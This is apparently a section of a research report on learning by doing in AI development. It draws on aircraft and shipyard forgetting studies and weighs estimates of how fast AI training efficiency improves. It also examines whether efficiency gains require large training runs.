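Firms can also lose know-how without anyone else gaining it. The best-known example is the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed made between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed built only 250 of them, and its output swung between 4 and 42 a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the labour hours for all but the last 12. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, peaking again with the 181st aircraft in March 1980.

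Wright's law can't explain a rise in costs, because cumulative output never falls. Benkard therefore used a measure of experience that decays:

E(t) = δ·E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is experience in month t, q is the number of aircraft built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96. At that rate, a firm that stopped production would have 61% of its experience left after a year. Decay also limits how much experience a firm can accumulate. If it builds the same number of aircraft every month, its experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), or 25 months' worth of output.

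Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed's workers held its know-how. The company laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them when orders recovered. A union agreement made this worse by letting senior workers claim vacant jobs and, during layoffs, take junior colleagues' jobs. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs, and the company then had to retrain them.

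Lockheed also changed the product in 1978, when it began making a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Benkard estimated that only 70% of the experience gained from building one version carried over to the other. The first aircraft of the new version therefore took about 25% more labour than another of the old version would have. Both versions came off the same production line, so even less experience would probably carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

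If know-how decays, firms benefit from practising quickly. Benkard calculated that Lockheed would have used 13% less labour per aircraft if it had built a single version at 40 a year instead of 20.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations fit Lockheed's case at least as well as forgetting does. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas and knew the production lines there. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how the three modelled the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner. They included strikes, parts shortages and the effect of airlines taking parts from unfinished aircraft to repair their existing ones, and these disruptions explained the rise in costs without any forgetting. The same approach also reduced the apparent role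 of forgetting in the L-1011, although the researchers had only a rough substitute for data on Lockheed's parts shortages.

They also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, which they took as evidence that firms don't forget on a large scale. But a strike is a weak test of forgetting. At Benkard's rate of decay, Lockheed would have lost about 12% of its experience during its three-month strike in 1977, and its labour hours would have risen by about 8%, which is not much more than a slight increase. Supervisors also worked on the production line during strikes, whereas a firm can permanently lose experienced workers in a long slump.

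Economists have revised their estimates for wartime shipyards even more. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that know-how from production decayed rapidly. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo, who puts the paper's estimate at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would have 3% to 14% of its know-how left after a year.

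Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting from the original records in the National Archives, accounting for changes in the mix of ships. The new estimates were much lower than earlier ones and consistent with no forgetting. Hidalgo puts them at 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% of the knowledge after a year.

The early claims of very rapid forgetting look wrong, at least for ships. A loss of a few percent a month is plausible where experienced workers leave and firms have to train new ones. However, Ilzetzki found that the effect of past output faded quickly in wartime aircraft plants, which is a reason not to dismiss faster decay entirely. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry where firms learn by doing. The cases known at the time were aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all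 rely on a lot of labour and have high staff turnover.

An AI lab can keep much of its know-how in code and written records, so it may lose less of it than an aircraft plant would. But when a researcher moves to a competing lab, the original lab loses experience, as Lockheed did when it laid off welders, and the competitor may gain it.

### How long a lead lasts

Whether an early start still helps with the next product depends on how much know-how leaks, how quickly it decays and how much of it the new product uses. Suppose a leader has made Q units of the old product and a follower has made none. The leader's head start on the new product, measured in units of experience, is roughly:

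H = Q · (1 − s) · δ^T · r

Here s is the share of the leader's experience that leaks to the follower, δ^T is the share that survives for T months, and r is the share that the new product can reuse. Suppose the leader has made 100 units, 30% of that experience leaks, 4% of the rest decays each month for a year, and the new product reuses 70%. The head start is then 100 × 0.7 × 0.61 × 0.7, or about 30 units. If the new product reuses only 13%, as Irwin and Klenow found for the step from 256K to 1M chips, the head start is about 6 units. These rates come from different industries, so the example shows only how they combine. Because the rates multiply, a leader that leaks nothing can still lose its head start if the next product can't reuse its experience.

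A head start also matters less as production grows. If the follower has 10 units of experience and the leader has 40, a 20% learning rate makes the leader's costs 36% lower. After each gains another 300 units, the leader's costs are only 3% lower. Chip makers produce millions of copies of each design, so an early advantage soon shrinks. A frontier lab does only a few very large runs, so it might never reach the flat part of the curve, and its head start could matter for as long as the know-how remains useful.

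At Benkard's rate of decay, the lab would lose half of what it learned from a run in about 17 months. The know-how from one expensive run would then give it only a temporary lead. To keep that lead, it would probably have to go on practising and pay the premium for going first again.

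## How fast is AI training becoming more efficient, and what does the rate follow?

The extra cost of going first depends on how fast training gets cheaper. A lab that postpones a $1 billion run for a year saves $500 million if efficiency doubles in that time, or $900 million if it rises tenfold. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from little more than 1x to 60x, and the common figure of 3x is based mainly on models trained before 2024.

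It also matters what drives the improvement, because that determines how much of the discount would remain if labs waited.

Researchers usually measure efficiency gains indirectly, by subtracting what they think extra compute contributed from the total improvement in models and crediting the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital can't explain. If researchers overestimate the contribution of compute, they therefore underestimate the efficiency gains, and vice versa.

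### Tracking a score and fitting a formula

The simpler method is to pick a test score and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. At OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained popular open-source models and found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it originally did. Dario Amodei, whose team published the study and who now runs Anthropic, has put the efficiency gain at about 1.68x a year.

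This method needs very few assumptions but a lot of data, and outsiders often don't know how much compute a commercial model took to train. With only a few models at each score, the estimates can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, continuing at that pace for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million.

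The other method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, along with its size, the amount of data it learned from and its date. With compute as the only input, their formula would look like this:

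ln L = k − β·ln C − γ·t

Suppose the loss is L = kC^(−β)e^(−γt), where C is training compute, t is the date in years and k is a constant. β measures how much extra compute helps, and γ measures how much the loss falls each year when compute stays the same. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(γ/β) a year. If β and γ are both 0.05, efficiency improves 2.7x a year. If β is really 0.10 and γ stays the same, efficiency improves only 1.6x a year, so the estimated rate is very sensitive to the estimate of β.

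Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. The published paper reports a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to an annual efficiency gain of about 2.8x, with a 90% interval of about 1.5x to 64x.

They also estimated that larger models and datasets had produced 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, and better methods the other 5% to 40%. Two gaps in the study affect any comparison with newer figures. It couldn't separate better data from better use of the same data, and it covered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It left out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

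### Labs choose how much compute to use

The formula assumes that on any date, every lab has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the result, because labs decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula attributes the gains from both to compute. β is then too high, so γ/β is too low and efficiency is improving faster than estimated. The error is reversed if labs use good methods in place of compute. A lab with excellent methods might lead with a modest training run while rivals with worse methods compensate with enormous runs. Compute would then look less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of progress would be too high.

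Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The formula gave 16.5% when better methods went with more training data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much labs' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that vary model size and the amount of data while keeping the method fixed give a slope of about 0.37 for data, whereas Ho and colleagues' formula gives about 0.04. Dividing by a slope that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If this were the only error, compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

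The way labs choose their compute probably doesn't explain the whole mismatch between the two slopes. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, and the slopes come from different formulas. The experimenters' formula includes a floor below which the loss can't fall, while Ho and colleagues' preferred version leaves it out. If only a tenth of a model's loss lies above the floor, a slope of 0.37 in that part appears as a slope of 0.037 in the total. Much of the mismatch could therefore exist even if labs had chosen their compute at random. Whitfill's general objection still stands, but we don't know the direction of the error.

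One way to reduce the problem is to estimate the benefit of compute within families of models trained with the same methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a common scale of capability. They then measured how capability rose with compute within three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. Their results implied that efficiency at the frontier improved about 6x a year on average.

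The estimates for the three families differed widely, though, at 5x, 4x and 20x, with 95% intervals that together ran from 1x to 50x. Each family had only four models, so the result depends heavily on a dozen models from one company.

### Estimates from 2026

Anson Ho, first author on both studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His rough best guess was that training efficiency improves 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. His estimate is higher than the 2024 one partly because it covers all training compute, including post-training.

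Ho calculates a lower rate, about 2x to 5x a year, from a simple comparison of OpenAI's models. gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He also worried that 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and doesn't look that different. He suspects that much of the gap comes from better data and from methods that help more in larger training runs.

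Steven Byrnes is more sceptical. In his February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that the core training algorithm has improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. That excludes the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. It also excludes better data, which he thinks has mattered a good deal.

As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, attributes 6x of that 600-fold saving over seven years to cheaper hardware and 2.5x to better use of it. The remaining 40x, from better algorithms and data, comes to about 1.7x a year. This breakdown is a guess, but the total saving is real and makes 10x a year unlikely at GPT-2's level, though larger models could have improved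 faster.

Later papers from 2026 have mostly reused older measurements. In June, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cited gains of about 6x a year. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) gave a range of 3x to 60x. The newest figure is from late October, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x.

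The pooled figure relies mainly on the cost of using models rather than training them, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. It therefore doesn't mean that progress has slowed since Ho's review. In the study, which is about whether AI research could accelerate without more chips or people, the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

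### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

People often use "algorithmic progress" to mean three different rates. One is how fast better methods improve the most capable models. Nobody has tried old methods at today's scale, so measuring this rate requires guessing how well they would have worked. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed a gain that large in their data.

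Another measure is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated this using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The slopes had a weighted average of about 60x a year and a median of 16x, and ranged from 2x to about 30,000x across levels. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

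One critic argued that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which began some of the lines, used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models would easily look efficient beside them. Scher removed both models, and the average fell only to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted this but added that developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training for a given score partly because they use more compute each time they answer. Even so, the critic thought 3x was too low and expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

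Followers can improve faster than the frontier because they know a result is possible and can train on the outputs of the model that achieved it. A single lab that waits while its rivals train can therefore expect something like the catch-up rate. If every lab waits, there is no new model to copy, so waiting will reduce the compute needed by less. Scher's 60x is partly a result of other labs' early spending, so it isn't evidence of what would happen without that spending.

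The third rate is the fall in the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looked at open-weight models, which should sell close to cost because anyone can run them. After it also adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price still fell about 3x a year. The cost of running the best models rose 3x to 18x a year, because these models were bigger and did more reasoning.

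A model can become cheaper to use without becoming cheaper to train. Training compute is roughly six times the product of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, while the cost of an answer depends mostly on the number of parameters. A developer who halves a model's size and doubles its training data spends about the same on training, but about half as much on each answer.

| What falls | Source | Annual gain | Range | Cost of a $1 billion run a year later |
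|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | 1.5x–64x | $333 million |
| Training compute for a fixed capability, frontier models | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x | $167 million |
| All training compute for a fixed capability | Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x | $100 million |
| Training compute to match an earlier model | Scher, 2025 | 16x or 60x | 2x–200x | $63 million or $17 million |
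| Price of using a model, after adjustments | Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | – | – |

Byrnes notes that Gundlach and colleagues' 3x, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate and Amodei's guess of about 4x measure different things, although the first looks like confirmation of the other two. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, the lab might record a 1.5x efficiency gain. But training the model still takes the same number of operations, and the lab has already counted the new chips as growth in compute.

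### Time, compute or research effort?

Even a perfect estimate of the rate wouldn't explain what causes it. The formula in the 2024 study can separate the effect of a model's own training compute from the effect of its date, because labs train models of many sizes in the same year. But the effect of the date combines the effects of everything that had changed by then, including how much compute the whole field had used, how many researchers it employed and what they had published.

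Researchers have made different assumptions about what drives efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that efficiency grows steadily with time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), assumed that it depends on the compute used for experiments, partly because this made their model simpler. Tadepalli measured research effort by the number of staff at frontier labs, which has grown about 2.3x a year. None of these researchers tested their assumption against the others.

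They would have trouble doing so, because all three quantities have grown at fairly steady rates, the same difficulty that economists face with experience curves. Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year, compute grows 4x and research staff grow 2.3x. Three rules then fit the past equally well:

- Efficiency triples every year, whatever the labs do.
- Efficiency is proportional to cumulative compute raised to the power 0.79, because 4^0.79 is about 3.
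- Efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power 1.3, because 2.3^1.3 is also about 3.

If growth in compute slows to 2x a year while hiring continues as before, the rules based on time and research effort still predict a gain of 3x. The rule based on compute predicts about 2.1x in the first year, falling towards 1.7x. If the whole industry stopped using training compute for a year, the time rule predicts that the cost of a $1 billion run would fall to $333 million, while the compute rule predicts that it would stay at $1 billion. The research rule also gives $333 million, but only if researchers could be as productive without their experiments, which seems very unlikely.

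Past changes in the growth of compute offer a little evidence against a close link between compute and efficiency. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study reports that the compute used for language models rose sharply around 2018 and 2019. They tested whether efficiency had improved faster after various dates and found a pronounced difference only for the start of 2017, with a slight speed-up for later dates. However, they had too little data to detect a moderate change.

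A more recent speed-up is harder to interpret. According to Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, the capabilities of the best models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute, by contrast, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Reasoning models arrived later in 2024, so a new method may explain much of the change. However, sales of AI chips had surged in 2023, and labs could have used the extra chips for experiments that led to the new method. The study's test for speed-ups also gave false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data.

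Efficiency may depend on the size of the current training run rather than on accumulated experience. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

Labs may also have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected more compute every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. If so, efficiency could keep improving after compute stopped growing, even if it followed compute closely in the past.

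### What could tell them apart

A long slowdown in compute would be the most direct test of what the rate follows, but it hasn't happened yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, slower than in 2023. But spending on compute is still growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. It wouldn't be enough for final training runs to stop growing, because labs could keep expanding their experiments. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

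Export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, so they partly test whether a lab's efficiency depends mainly on its own compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If efficiency does depend mainly on a lab's own compute, Chinese labs should improve more slowly than American ones. Keeping pace wouldn't prove that compute is unimportant, because Chinese labs can learn from American models and publications and have a stronger reason to look for savings.

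A better comparison would use models that had unusually large or small amounts of compute for their year, as *Revisiting algorithmic progress* recommends. It would also help to train models with old methods at today's scale and with new methods at the old scale. But techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, so testing only small models could give a misleading picture of progress.

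Frontier labs are in the best position to answer the question because they know how much compute each run and experiment used, when they adopted each method and how many people worked on it. Amodei has written that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x, so they evidently measure these gains. Hernandez and Brown urged developers in 2020 to report training efficiency over time, noting that ordinary experiments already produce the data.

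Labs' records would be most useful for periods when their compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of their methods, such as a late delivery of chips. Whitfill recommends looking for such events, or assigning compute to projects at random. If a research team found improvements just as fast during a compute shortage, compute probably wasn't limiting its progress.

Coding agents may soon also help test whether training efficiency depends mostly on how much research gets done. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month. That is far faster than the company's compute is growing. If the amount of research is what mostly matters, efficiency at OpenAI should now start to improve faster. If it doesn't, the most likely explanations are that the agents add little useful research or that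 their ideas have to wait for compute before they can be tested.

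## Which efficiency gains need large training runs?

Developers may owe most of their gains in training efficiency to methods that work best in large runs. Whether that supports early spending depends on what it means for a gain to need scale, because people use the idea for three different claims:

1. The gain from a method grows with the size of the run.
2. Researchers can notice the gain only in large runs.
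3. Only a lab that has practised large runs can discover the method.

A lab can wait and still get all of an efficiency gain that simply grows with model size, whenever it trains a large model. But if researchers can notice a gain only in large runs, somebody has to pay for those runs, though a lab may be able to leave that to a rival. The learning-by-doing defence needs some gains to be discoverable only in large runs, because otherwise a lab has no reason to do the practising itself.

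### Small models and a long extrapolation

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose latest version appeared in November 2026, provides the best evidence that gains grow with scale. The paper is an attempt to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one improvement at a time. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced a modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. AdamW, a newer method of adjusting the parameters, gave a gain of 1.67x, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44x. Most other changes gave smaller gains.

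These gains don't multiply. When the researchers reversed four improvements at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results had suggested 3.55 times. The modern Transformer's combined gain over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced in language modelling, was 7.9x, whereas multiplying the gains from the individual parts would give 21.7x. The researchers compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in the Model T. Testing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

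Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models and for better datasets and tokenization raises the total to about 76x. That is still about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes to see whether the gap between them changed. They fitted this formula to each type:

L − 1.9 = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and a is a constant. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so ten times the compute lowers the avoidable loss by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. To match an LSTM that gets ten times more compute, a Transformer needs only about 5.3 times more, so its advantage grows by a factor of 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer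 to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers take as a 2023 training budget, the formula gives a 352x efficiency gain for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They credit another 3.7x to a correction in how developers divide compute between model size and data, and 2.6x to innovations that don't depend on scale. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x. On a log scale, where multipliers add, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

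An earlier version of the paper gave larger totals, including the 21,400x that Forethought quotes, although that figure runs to 2025. The estimate is fragile because the largest Transformers in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters. They took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the usual approximation, so the extrapolation covers almost five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x, even with the result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed.

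Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them. The researchers ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI suspects is the main source of progress, and they left out everything after 2023. But the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured gain when the exponents shift by 25%, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

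The paper also estimates the apparent efficiency gain from using one method in ever larger runs. The same mixture-of-experts Transformer, trained with more compute each year, would appear to become about 63% more efficient a year compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient compared with an ordinary Transformer. A lab that already uses Transformers can't save money by waiting for this kind of progress, because next year the same method will need just as much compute to reach today's capability. Waiting may therefore save less than common estimates suggest, at least when those estimates rely on comparisons with much older methods. This strengthens the case for training now, but for a reason unrelated to learning by doing.

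### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it can have many parameters without using them all each time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took its estimate of the efficiency gain from this design, at most 2x, from earlier papers and treated the gain as independent of scale, but 2x may be too low.

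Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to compare mixtures of experts with dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Most of their comparisons used between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The mixtures' advantage grew steadily with compute, and extrapolating the trend to 10^22 FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 7x for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

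They then tested the prediction with a larger run. A mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.85 billion at a time, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters after both had trained on the same trillion tokens. The dense model needed about seven times as much compute.

Researchers had therefore learned from small runs both that the gain existed and how it would grow. The fitted formula implies that such a model's advantage rises by only about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, so they could already see a severalfold gain at the bottom of the range. The larger run confirmed the forecast, which is useful to a company about to spend far more, but it didn't produce the method.

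The best design also changed with scale. Some experts process every piece of text, and below 10^20 FLOP the models did best when these made up about 17% of the experts in use. Above that, 8% was better. A lab could avoid wasting a little compute by following this trend instead of copying the settings of its small runs.

Nobody has settled how large the gain is. Forethought cites another study that puts it at 20x at only 10^20 FLOP. If either figure is more accurate than 2x, the 88% figure understates how much scale-dependent methods contributed to past progress.

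### Filters that stop helping

Other methods help in small runs but lose their value in large ones. Developers usually filter the web pages they train on, keeping the text they judge to be good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested five filters on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The strictest filter kept only about 2% of the text.

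The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and models of at least 330 million parameters. A developer with a lot of compute soon runs out of filtered text and has to reuse it. Large models can also handle low-quality text, and they even benefited from extra documents with their words shuffled.

With larger collections of text, it takes much more compute before filtering hurts performance. A model with a billion parameters had to go through the 670-million-token sample about once before unfiltered text worked better. It needed about three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten through one of 10 billion. Extending the pattern to 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP. They put the largest pre-training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2,000 times less, so frontier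 labs still have good reason to filter.

The best filter may become less strict long before that. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the ideal share of one dataset to keep grew in proportion to C^0.14, where C is training compute. Small runs did best on the top 3% of the text, but the formula gives 10% at 10^23 FLOP. If the formula holds up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the ideal share there is about a third. For another dataset, the ideal share grew faster, in proportion to C^0.25.

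Data filtering is a clear example of Sholto Douglas's worry that a team could collect improvements that work in small runs and fail in large ones. A lab that chose its filter at 10^20 FLOP and never checked again would throw away useful text. But the researchers who described the problem work at Stanford, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. They compared several small scales and found that the gain from filtering shrinks as scale increases. They can't find out on a university's budget whether the pattern continues to 10^30 FLOP.

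### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute, so it matters a lot whether this gain depends on scale.

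Forethought argues that reinforcement learning probably does need a capable starting model, because a model that never succeeds gives the training no successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model gets 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will find no correct answer to about 98% of the problems, compared with 19% if it succeeds once in ten. A moderately better starting model can therefore turn a useless training method into a very good one. Forethought also cites studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones.

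No one has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and several rounds of data selection, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. It may also help most on tasks unlike those used in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

The argument is plausible, but it shows only that a lab needs a capable starting model, not experience of training one. The lab could start with a model that another developer has released.

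### When small runs gave the wrong answer

The best test of whether labs must practise at scale is a mistake the field made in 2020. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more data. An OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the ideal model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data.

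OpenAI used this rule to choose the size of GPT-3, and other developers followed it. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the exponent should be about 0.5, so that model size and data both grow 3.2-fold. The team used the new rule to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models that had used similar amounts of compute.

The mistake hardly mattered at the scale where researchers made it. According to Forethought, the two rules do about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but following the wrong one is less efficient by a factor of ten or more at the frontier. This seems to be strong evidence for the learning-by-doing defence, since researchers drew the wrong conclusion from small runs and corrected it only with larger ones.

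But small runs can give the right answer too. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, about the same scale as the original. They then corrected the experiment one step at a time:

| Experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
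| Also count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also plan the step sizes for each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop that last change and tune the settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The first figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team had adjusted its original result of 0.88. Leaving out the final layer understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. During the warm-up, engineers gradually increase how far the parameters move at each step. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, so the small models were still warming up when they should have finished training. Every run also processed about half a million tokens per step, so the small models had only a few hundred steps in which to learn.

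All three errors were largest in the smallest runs, which made the trend too steep. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind may not have seen the errors because it worked at greater scale. At larger scale, the final layer is a negligible part of the model, a fixed warm-up is short relative to the run, and the model is less sensitive to its settings. A team could therefore get the right exponent either by training larger models or by taking more care with small ones.

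One full set of careful experiments, including the tuning behind it, took about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The resulting rule predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget that was within 15% of the size DeepMind chose.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked on an even smaller scale, training five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out those that represent vocabulary, as Kaplan had. They attribute most of the disagreement to this choice combined with the small size of Kaplan's models. Porian and colleagues give more weight to the warm-up and the settings, partly because they were explaining the original 0.88 rather than the adjusted figure.

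Both teams had the advantage of knowing the answer. In 2020 nobody knew that the exponent should be 0.5, so a careful researcher might have fixed one error, got 0.71 and stopped. However, Porian and colleagues found that a smooth curve fitted to the loss predicted larger runs well only after they had tuned the settings for each size, and extrapolated poorly with the uncorrected set-ups. A team in 2020 could therefore have noticed a problem by training a few moderately larger models and seeing that their losses didn't fit the curve.

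Practice with the largest models didn't correct the mistake. Developers trained GPT-3 and several other very large models under the wrong rule, and a single run can't show that a smaller model with more data would have done better. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind discovered this by training and comparing many models, most of them far smaller than the frontier models of the time. The team also misunderstood why its result differed from Kaplan's. It attributed the difference to the way Kaplan had reduced the step size during training, but changing this in Porian's experiments moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

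Larger experiments helped because careless choices affected them less. The episode supports spending on systematic comparisons at medium scale, which a lab can make without first training the world's largest model.

### How large a run has to be to reveal a gain

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, makes the stronger claim that labs needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. Josephson's team surveyed published models and ran tests on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three innovations that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5x. The team attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to methods that depend on compute, above all the Transformer.

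The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but its inventors didn't need practice at large scale to find it. Researchers at Google introduced the architecture in 2017, years before anyone trained a model at the scale where it would be hundreds of times more efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found it several times more efficient than an LSTM even in runs of around 10^15 FLOP. The study's final experiments, which also showed that the gap grows, took three days on eight Nvidia V100 processors.

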